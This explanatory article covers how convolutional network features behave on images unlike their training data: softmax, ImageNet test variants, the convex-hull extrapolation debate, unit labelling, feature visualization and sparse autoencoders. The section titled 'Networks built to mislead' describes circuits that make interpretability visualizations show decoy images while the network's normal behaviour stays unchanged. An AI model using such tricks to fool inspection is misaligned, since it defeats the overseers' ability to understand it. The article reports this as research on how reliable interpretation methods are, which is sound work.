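# How convolutional network features behave on images far from their training data

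## Convolutional features and what counts as an image far from the training data

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, to turn it into a list of numbers called features. Most of the CNNs discussed here learned their filters from photographs sorted into a fixed set of classes, but people also use their features for other images, such as drawings, micrographs and medical scans. A CNN can compute features for any image resized to fit its input. How meaningful those features are for an image unlike the training photographs depends on what the features are and on what "unlike" means.

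### From pixels to a feature vector

A colour photograph enters the network as a block of numbers. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the block holds 150,528 numbers. A filter is a much smaller block of weights, for instance 27 weights covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It repeats this across the image, and the resulting grid of sums is a feature map. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large sums at vertical edges where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and sums near zero on a blank wall. The network then replaces every negative sum with zero.

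Each layer applies many filters, and each filter produces one feature map, or channel. A unit is one channel of one layer, and it responds to one learned pattern wherever that pattern occurs in the image. Filters in the second layer run over the feature maps of the first, so they pick up combinations of edges and colours, and later layers pick up combinations of those. The network also shrinks the maps between layers, often by pooling, which keeps only the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood. A single position in a late layer therefore depends on a large part of the image.

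ResNet-50, a fifty-layer CNN that many experiments in this field use, begins with 64 filters and ends with 2,048 feature maps, each 7 by 7. It averages each map to a single number. These 2,048 averages form the feature vector, and the vector's geometric length is the feature norm. Because of the averaging, the vector records how strongly each pattern occurs but very little about where.

On top sits a linear classifier. For each class $k$ it holds 2,048 weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and it computes a score $z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$ from the feature vector $f$. The softmax function turns the scores into the network's probabilities:

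$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training starts from random weights and adjusts the filters and classifier together, in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label on the training images.

The exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the outputs sum to one. So for any picture, the classifier divides all the probability among the listed classes and has no output for "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, since adding the same constant to each $z_k$ doesn't change the outputs. A picture that scores poorly on every class can therefore get the same probabilities as one that scores well on every class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. Unless someone adds a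 rule for rejecting images, the classifier labels the selfie as a dish. The survey attributes the problem to the closed-world assumption that every test image comes from the same distribution as the training images.

### ImageNet and its training distribution

The training distribution is the population of images from which the training set is drawn. For the networks discussed here, that set usually comes from the part of ImageNet used in an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people check them by hand. Each image has one label from 1,000 classes. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 annotated images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), 50,000 of these form the validation set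 and 100,000 the test set, which leaves 1,281,167 for training.

This population consists of whatever images the collectors would have found if they had kept collecting in the same way, and nobody can write it down as a formula. Their method favored some kinds of images over others. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators were told to include only photographs, not paintings or drawings, although a few classes, such as "triceratops", contain many artistic renditions anyway. The choice of classes was also uneven, with 118 dog breeds among the thousand, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

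Several later test sets depart from ImageNet on purpose:

- ImageNet-R, from the same paper by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced, holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
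- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, holds 7,500 ordinary photographs of 200 listed classes that ResNet-50 gets wrong.
- ImageNet-O, from the same work as ImageNet-A, holds 2,000 images of classes outside the thousand to which ResNet-50 nonetheless gives a confident label.

The last two contain pictures selected based on ResNet-50's errors, so its poor results on them are partly due to that selection. Other networks' results on them are more informative.

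### Three ways of leaving the training distribution

An out-of-distribution image is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. It can show a familiar class in an unfamiliar style or an unfamiliar class in a familiar style, or it can be another kind of image altogether.

The literature describes these cases with two kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the image $X$ while the classes stay the same, and semantic shift introduces new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) divides the attributes of an image into semantic ones, $Y_S$, which determine its category, and covariate ones, $Y_C$, which can vary without changing it. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $Y_S$, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of $Y_C$. The paper's example is a car-recognition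 system trained in daytime, for which a bicycle is a semantic shift and nightfall is a covariate shift. This definition improves on the formal one the paper starts with, in which semantic shift leaves the distribution of $X$ unchanged. That can hardly hold for images, because photographs of a new animal are also new inputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues likewise say that a shift in the label distribution $P(Y)$ brings a shift in $P(X)$.

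Many papers use "out-of-distribution" more narrowly. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection methods, counts only new classes. A training class shown in an unusual style remains in-distribution because the classifier should handle it. The paper calls new classes "near" if they look similar to the training data and "far" if they also look different. Yang, Zhou and colleagues base the definition on the classifier's purpose. They treat new classes as the standard case, but would also count a change of appearance for a medical classifier that should act only on images just like its training data.

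Four pictures show how these definitions work for a network trained on ImageNet.

An out-of-domain image differs from the training images in medium, sensor or subject area. A sketch of an Afghan hound is out-of-domain because of its medium, but one of ImageNet's thousand labels is still correct for it. AlexNet, an early and influential CNN, labeled one such sketch from ImageNet-Sketch "swab (mop)" with a probability of 0.74. A cartoon dog of no particular breed is a harder case because no label fits it. Russakovsky and colleagues chose the classes so that none contains another, and since the breeds are classes, "dog" cannot be one. The cartoon therefore differs from the training images in class as well as in style.

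A photograph of a dog whose breed is not among the training labels is an unseen-class image. The lawn, lighting, fur and camera are all as in the training set, and only the label is missing. ImageNet-O has comparable cases, such as *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not an ImageNet class although "triceratops" is. For the unlisted breed, the network picks the most similar listed one, which is good enough for separating dogs from cats but not for a breed registry.

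Relative to ImageNet, a chest X-ray is both out of domain and of an unseen class, because it comes from a different sensor, shows a different subject and fits none of the labels. For a network trained on chest X-rays, a photograph of a hound would be the foreign image. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features that identify a domain from those that identify a class, and observes that knowing an image is an X-ray helps to reject foreign images but not to make a diagnosis. The paper also nests domains inside one another, such as cats within mammals within animals. A dog would then be out of domain for a network trained only on cats, while a new breed would be just another class for ImageNet, so whether an image is out of domain or only of an unseen class depends on how broad the training set is. The paper counts ImageNet among the datasets so varied that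 almost no domain features remain, but this seems to overstate the variety of a collection made almost entirely of photographs.

Random noise, with each pixel value drawn independently, has no subject, so it makes little sense to ask whether its class or style has changed. The umbrella definition still covers it, because a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object would not include it.

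### Why "outside the range of the data" is a poor definition

Noise seems farther from the training set than an unlisted terrier, but "farther" needs a measure. With a single variable there is an obvious one: if the training values run from 2 to 9, then 5 is inside the range and 14 outside. The usual extension to many variables is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points,

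$$\text{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \Big\{ \sum_i \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under the definition based on this hull, a model interpolates on images inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates on images outside it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that practically every new image falls outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball lands in the hull of those points goes to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ falls short of it. Taken at face value, this threshold is about 11 trillion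 points in 100 dimensions, and a million points are enough only up to about 51 dimensions. The reason is that volume in high dimensions is concentrated near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. The outer 1% of the radius holds 2% of a disc's area, but 63% of a ball's volume in 100 dimensions and more than 99.99% in 1,000 dimensions. In high enough dimensions, nearly all new points land in that outer shell, where there are too few training points to surround them.

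Photographs are not uniformly distributed in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real data, including the 512-number feature vectors of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. With 10 randomly selected features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training set. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. It can't be higher with all 512, because a point inside the full hull stays inside when coordinates are dropped. Yet these are ordinary test images of the kind the network classifies well.

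The convex hull also contains images that don't resemble the training photographs. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training photographs is inside the hull by definition, but it is a blur with no recognizable content.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the high dimensionality is only apparent. He trained small networks, some of them CNNs, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each network had a final hidden layer of 128 numbers, which a second network compressed through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructed. Eight numbers in the bottleneck, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With sixteen numbers, about half did,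 so he could test whether lying inside the hull made a correct label more likely. Closeness to a training image predicted correct labels better than hull membership, which gave no reliable help across the datasets and networks.

The two papers disagree about whether networks extrapolate, but much of the disagreement is about which space to draw the hull in. Both papers find that hull membership is a poor predictor of performance. Bonnasse-Gahot's evidence for distance as a predictor is stronger than any evidence for hull membership, but it comes from small networks and from test images of the same kind as the training images, so it doesn't establish how well distance predicts performance on an X-ray.

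### Distance, and the space in which to measure it

Two formulas do most of the work. For feature vectors $a$ and $b$, the Euclidean distance is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

and the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $\|a\| = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$ is the feature norm. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, because they point the same way. So cosine similarity ignores how strongly the network responds and compares only the proportions among its features. If one first scales both vectors to length 1, then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, and the two measures rank neighbours identically. ResNet-50's final features are never negative, so the cosine between two of them lies between 0 and 1.

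Either formula also works on raw pixels, but the results can be odd. Averaging the training photographs produces a blur whose mean squared Euclidean distance to them is half that between two photographs picked independently. Using features is meant to give better results, but those results depend on the layer. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation at four successive depths. Images of the other six classes produced nearly the same activations as familiar images in the early layers and differed only in later ones, as one would expect if the early layers respond to edges and textures. Photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) stood out in the early layers, but some of that difference faded in deeper ones. Peak activation is a cruder measure than distance, but the result shows that an image can look foreign at one layer and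 fairly ordinary at another.

Distance from the training data can also be measured for whole datasets. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) train a small classifier to tell a dataset from the training data, with a score of 0.5 meaning indistinguishable and 1 meaning perfectly separable. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections in the feature space of another CNN. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, compared with 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. By this measure the photographs in ImageNet-A are far from ImageNet, though the graduate students who collected them could still name about 90% of them correctly, by the paper's estimate.

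## What single units respond to in unfamiliar images

The distance between two feature vectors does not show which patterns in an X-ray or a cartoon produced them. Identifying those patterns requires knowing what individual units respond to, which people have to work out after training. They usually either run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most, or use feature visualization, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the unit responds strongly. Both methods produce a few pictures that people use to label the unit, for example as a "face detector", but the label may not hold for images unlike those pictures.

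### Top-activating images

To find the images in a dataset that most strongly activate a unit, researchers compute the unit's feature map for every image and sort the images by the highest value in each map. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that displays the nine highest-scoring training patches for each unit of a network almost identical to AlexNet. The tool also shows live how every unit responds to a webcam picture or an image file.

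The nine image patches that most strongly activated unit 151 of the fifth convolutional layer all showed human faces, but the unit also responded to a cat's face and to the faces of lions in a photograph. The top nine patches for unit 2 of the same layer suggested that it detected dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket.

ImageNet has classes for both cats and lions, so the label "human face detector" would have been wrong even within the training distribution. The top nine images are about 0.0007% of the training set. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for human faces and 8 for cat faces. If the dataset contains nine good human faces, no cat will appear in the top nine, but later layers will still receive an activation of 8 whenever an image contains a cat face.

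A label can also name the wrong part of the top images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but is labeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. The proposed remedy is to compare the top images with similar ones that don't activate the unit, and to keep only what distinguishes the two groups. This error matters more outside the dataset, where objects that usually appear together may appear separately. The unit would respond to a warehouse full of cartons but might not respond to a line drawing of a cat.

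A dataset can't show how a unit responds to something the dataset doesn't contain. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels for a unit and a text-to-image model to generate an image for each label, then measures how strongly the unit responds to the images. One unit first got the label "pool table", but in later rounds it responded more strongly to images of weightlifting.

A unit's label sometimes still fits on unfamiliar input. Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at people in rooms with no ImageNet object in view. The network's class probabilities fluctuated widely with camera noise alone, and its last three layers were similarly unstable. The fifth-layer units for faces, shoulders and text were much steadier, and unit 151 kept responding to faces as their size, pose and lighting changed. ImageNet has no face class, but training produced a face unit anyway because faces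 are useful evidence for other classes.

### Optimizing an image from noise

Feature visualization needs no dataset once the network is trained. For a unit with activation $a_i(x)$ on image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a_i(x) - R(x) \big)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The procedure resembles training, except that the filters stay fixed and the pixels change. At each step, one calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the activation, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it.

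Without the penalty, the result is usually a mess of extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns that excites the unit strongly but shows a person nothing, much like the fooling images that networks label with confidence. Yosinski and colleagues therefore followed each step with a correction $r$:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left( x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. One correction multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another blurs the image to remove fine patterns, but this also softens real edges.

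*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes two further kinds of regularizer. One randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each optimization step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The other confines the search to images that a generative model considers realistic. The paper places all these methods on a spectrum from no regularization to searching the dataset for existing images. Stronger regularization makes the images more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the assumptions about natural images. For example, if an optimized picture shows a dog with a well-formed body, the body may come from the regularizer.

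One argument for optimizing an image to activate a unit is that it separates what causes the response from what usually accompanies it. If a unit responds only to cartons, making pixels look like a cat does not raise its activation, so optimization should not add a cat, even if cats often appear with cartons in photos.

A single optimized image can still mislead because it shows only one extreme. For a mid-level unit of Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), optimization produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once and added a term that penalized similarity among them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour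 and texture resembled dog fur.

### Units that respond to several things

A multifaceted unit responds to several very different views of what people would call one thing. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for these facets systematically, starting with the class scores at the end of an AlexNet-like network. For each class, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters by their features in a late layer. They then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre and started the optimization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

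The ten starting points led to ten different pictures. For "grocery store", these included rows of produce, a storefront seen from the parking lot and a scene with a cashier. For "movie theater", they included rows of seats inside and the façade outside, by day and by night. The network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of the images optimized for "grocery store", with "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same method to hidden units, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most strongly. They found no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object.

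A polysemantic unit responds to things with no evident connection. Olah and colleagues show a unit in Inception-V1 that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The distinction between polysemantic and multifaceted units depends partly on vocabulary. Unit 151 looks multifaceted because the word "face" covers what it responds to in people, cats and lions. No common word covers both dog faces and flowers, so a unit that responds to those looks polysemantic.

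Both kinds cause the same difficulty with an unfamiliar image. The activation is a single number at each position, and we cannot tell from it which of the possible causes produced it. If the cat-and-car unit responds to a micrograph, the micrograph need not contain anything like a cat or a car. "Face detector" is therefore a hypothesis, supported so far by the images people have tested. To extend it to drawings, we would need to test drawings of faces, and also drawings of round things with two dark spots that are not faces.

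Several recent methods test the labels they assign to units. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a procedure that selects images with consistently high activation, derives candidate concepts from them, and then tests the candidates. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines whether a unit would keep its label with different test images. The method repeats the labeling on many resampled versions of the test set and returns a set of possible concepts for each unit, with a statistical guarantee on how often that set includes the true concept. Resampling photographs produces only photographs, so there is no reason to expect the guarantee to hold for a new kind of image, such as sketches.

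Unit labels that change with the data have also been reported in a language model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that some units in BERT looked interpretable from their top inputs in one collection of text but seemed to do something completely different in another. The 2025 paper attributes this partly to looking only at top inputs, which can confirm that a concept activates a unit without showing what else does.

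### Does the network process optimized images like photographs?

Optimized images are out-of-distribution because they start as noise and end as synthetic patterns that no camera would record. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small six-layer CNN to tell ImageNet photographs from optimized images at various stages of optimization, and it classified 99.49% of test images correctly. If the larger network being visualized also treats the two differently, an optimized image may explain little about how that network responds to a photograph.

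To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used the class scores of Inception-V1, because the meaning of each score is known in advance. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. They ran these images and ImageNet validation photographs through the network and compared the activations at each layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank their entries. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

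In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was near 0, meaning that an image optimized for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated things were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Low similarity in the earliest layers might be harmless, since two pictures of a cat can have different edges and colours, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

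The comparison seems to use every position in every feature map (802,816 values in the largest layer), so two images can score low because the same patterns appear in different places. Some of the gap may arise because optimized images often repeat a fragment all over the picture, while ImageNet photographs tend to have one central object.

After a reviewer asked whether the optimized images failed merely because they were out-of-distribution, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO has only classes absent from ImageNet. In both sets, two photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An unseen class is therefore not enough to cause the mismatch. But both sets contain only photographs,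 so the control did not test other kinds of images, such as sketches or X-rays.

### Networks built to mislead

The same researchers also altered networks so that the optimized images were unrelated to the units' normal behaviour. In one example, a new unit A responds to feathers in photographs but looks like a doughnut detector under feature visualization. It receives input from two helper units, one that copies an existing doughnut unit and one that copies an existing feather unit. The small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images pushes the doughnut helper below zero for photographs and the feather helper below zero for optimized images. When someone optimizes an image for A, starting from noise, the classifier keeps the doughnut helper active at every step, so a doughnut appears.

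Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of this circuit to every unit of Inception-V1's last layer, which let them shuffle the visualizations of the whole layer. In a variant, they made a unit's visualization look like the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Its predictions also stayed the same for 98.6% of the 5,878 NINCO images, which are photographs of classes it had not seen in training.

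Their other method needs no classifier. In a layer of ResNet-50, they replaced each unit's output $y$ with

$$\bar{y} = y + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(x, \bar{\Theta}) + b\big)$$

where $\bar{\Theta}$ is an added filter and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative values with zero. They made the constant $b$ so negative that the added term stays at zero for photographs. Optimized images usually drive a unit far beyond the range that photographs reach, which switches the term on. It then steers the optimization toward an image of the researchers' choice. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and the accuracy did not change at all.

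This is evidence that visualizations can be wrong, but it doesn't show that they are wrong in networks nobody has tampered with. Still, the second trick relies on a property of ordinary networks. Feature visualization involves activations that photographs don't produce, and a unit's behaviour on photographs doesn't determine its behaviour on those activations.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the problem. Feature visualization can at best find the images with the highest and lowest activation, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Without any further knowledge, one can guess that every other image has an activation halfway between them, and the error will be at most

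$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that for neural networks in general, no method of reading the two extreme images can guarantee anything better. For each network there is another with the same extremes but very different values in between, and no one can tell the two apart from the extremes alone. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't establish how often training produces such misleading functions.

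### The case for feature visualization

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they used it together with dataset examples, as with the fur unit. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualization to explore ideas rather than to confirm them.

Experiments with people also suggest that optimized images carry some information about a unit. Geirhos and colleagues report that Borowski and colleagues showed participants images optimized for a unit and asked which of two photographs would excite it more. People did better than chance, although top-activating photographs helped them more. This is compatible with the theorem, because the functions that networks learn may be easier to predict than the worst case. But one of the two photographs always produced an extremely high activation and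 the other an extremely low one, which makes the task much easier than predicting a unit's response to an arbitrary image, let alone an unfamiliar one.

A more constructive reply is to change the method. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), researchers start from a real photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and penalize changes to the network's own activations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a_i(x) - \lambda \, \| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \|$$

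Here $f_\ell$ is the activations of layer $\ell$, usually an early one, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the result must follow the original. The result is the same photograph with exaggerated versions of the features that excite the unit. The researchers then applied a version of the test by Geirhos and colleagues. With a suitable $\lambda$, the altered photographs matched the activations typical of their class more closely than real photographs of that class did. With $\lambda = 0$, they behaved more like ordinary feature visualizations.

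This answers the complaint that visualizations must follow unnatural paths through the network. But some of the success is expected, because the penalty rewards similarity in intermediate layers, which is also what the test measures. Starting from a photograph doesn't prevent tampering either. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated visualizations that began from a natural image, though without the penalty.

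The method can add features that played no part in the unit's response to the original image. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the iguana had barely activated that class. They therefore map which regions contributed to the original response and hide changes elsewhere. This matters for unfamiliar images because, without such a map, accentuating a face unit in a micrograph could easily produce a face that the unit had never responded to.

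### Activation atlases

Looking at units one by one misses another source of confusion, because the network usually responds with many units at once. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped these combinations for Inception-V1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet training images through the network and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position per image. Then they arranged the million lists of activations on a flat map so that similar lists lay close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the lists in each cell. Finally, they optimized an image to match each average and calculated which classes that average supported most.

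Comparing the maps for pairs of classes showed that some patterns supported seemingly unrelated classes. One pattern that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" looked round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using locomotive features to recognize air tanks. Another pattern supported both "great white shark" and "baseball", apparently because the red stitching on a white ball resembles a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

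Carter and colleagues tested these ideas with ordinary pictures, which gives stronger evidence than the optimized images alone. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". As the baseball grew, the label became "baseball". Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, produced the intended wrong label in about two out of five images. With the best patch size and corner for each image, the rate rose to about one in two. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't just hiding evidence for the original class.

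Some connections don't come from visual resemblance. Noodles pasted next to a frying pan pushed the label toward "wok", though less effectively, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more woks with noodles in them. The experiments covered only one network, and not every pair of classes they compared yielded such a patch. The resemblances probably matter more for unfamiliar images, because a metal cylinder can excite locomotive features in a picture that contains neither a train nor a diver.

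An atlas made from training images contains only the combinations of activations that those images produce. Carter and colleagues suggest collecting activations from a different dataset to explore what that dataset contains. Using drawings or scans would show how a network responds to them, but the optimized images in the atlas would still need checking against the original drawings or scans.

### Splitting features with sparse autoencoders

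If one unit responds to both cats and cars, perhaps the separate causes can be recovered from the pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. It takes a feature vector $x$, expands it into a longer list $z$, and reconstructs the original from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

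Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. A few active entries, called latents, must then represent each image. Ideally, one latent responds to cats and another to cars.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ImageNet features from three networks: a ResNet trained only on ImageNet, CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, a transformer rather than a CNN. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that leaves the features unchanged, on the SAE latents. They tested it on other kinds of image and compared it with a probe on the original features. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly before and after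 adding the SAE.

| Network | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |

Only three of nine results on sketches, difficult photographs and artistic renditions improved when Olson and colleagues split the networks' features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although they conclude that SAEs improve generalization to out-of-distribution images. DINOv2 lost almost nine points on the renditions. The ResNet, a conventional CNN, got worse on every test, which the researchers attribute to features that are too specific to ImageNet.

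They also found 90 latents in the DINOv2 layer they numbered 36 that each responded to all the ImageNet classes in a broader group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, and to no others. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 latents matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. Some SAE latents clearly matched categories that no single unit did, but these were only about 0.1% of the total.

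More importantly, these labels come from ImageNet classes, and the accuracy table measures all the latents together. Neither result shows whether the whale latent responds to a drawing of a whale or stays inactive for a drawing of a submarine. Testing this requires images whose concepts are already known. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes existing tests that use either collages of separate objects or bird pictures with one attribute changed, and identifies a lack of tests on complex images.

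The SAE itself can also divide concepts in the wrong places. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) that the usual training objective treats the patches of an image as independent, although neighbouring patches often show parts of the same thing. Their alternative accounts for these spatial connections. It beat standard SAEs in 96% of comparisons on average at recovering known concepts from synthetic data, and it gave more interpretable results on DINOv2, but its reconstructions lost some fine detail.

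If a network responds to a photograph and a drawing of the same thing with different units, no way of splitting its features can recover a shared concept. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained versions of CLIP with a ResNet-50 on controlled mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches and quick doodles. Models that did well on classes they had not seen in a given style shared more of their intermediate features between styles. But even models trained on all the other styles failed to recognize doodles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to doodles having so little in common with the other images that few of the network's intermediate features respond to both.

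## Texture, shape and the cues that carry over to new kinds of image

Training rewards a CNN for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that have little to do with what the object is. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* gives the example of telling tortoises from sea turtles. A person might check whether the shell is domed or flat and whether the animal has feet or fins. But sea turtles usually appear in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background also predicts the label. A network that relies on blue water will do well on new photographs but may fail on a pencil drawing of a sea turtle, which may have no water, colour or skin.

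Different kinds of image lack different cues. A line drawing keeps an object's contours but loses its surface detail. A painting usually keeps the colours and layout but replaces the texture of fur or bark with brushwork. A silhouette keeps only the outer boundary, and a quick doodle may get even that wrong. How well features carry over therefore depends on which cues the network learned to use. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 contradict part of the best-known account, which is that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mostly on texture.

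### Texture, local shape and global shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region with the same statistics throughout, such as elephant skin, where one patch looks much like the next. A shelf crowded with bottles also counts as a texture, though a single bottle does not. The paper defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette.

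Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, divide shape into global shape, the outline of the whole object, and local shape, the form of parts such as an eye or a wheel. They test the two by cutting an image into square tiles and shuffling them. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 by 3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the outline but leaves many parts whole. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, breaks up most of the parts too. Both grids preserve the texture inside the tiles.

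The boundary between texture and local shape is not sharp. A typewriter key has a shape, but a keyboard full of keys is a texture by the first definition. Much of the disagreement about CNNs is over whether the patterns they rely on most count as texture or local shape.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, who later led the work on misleading feature visualizations, and his colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of sixteen categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. Turning the objects grey made little difference. When the researchers turned them into black silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

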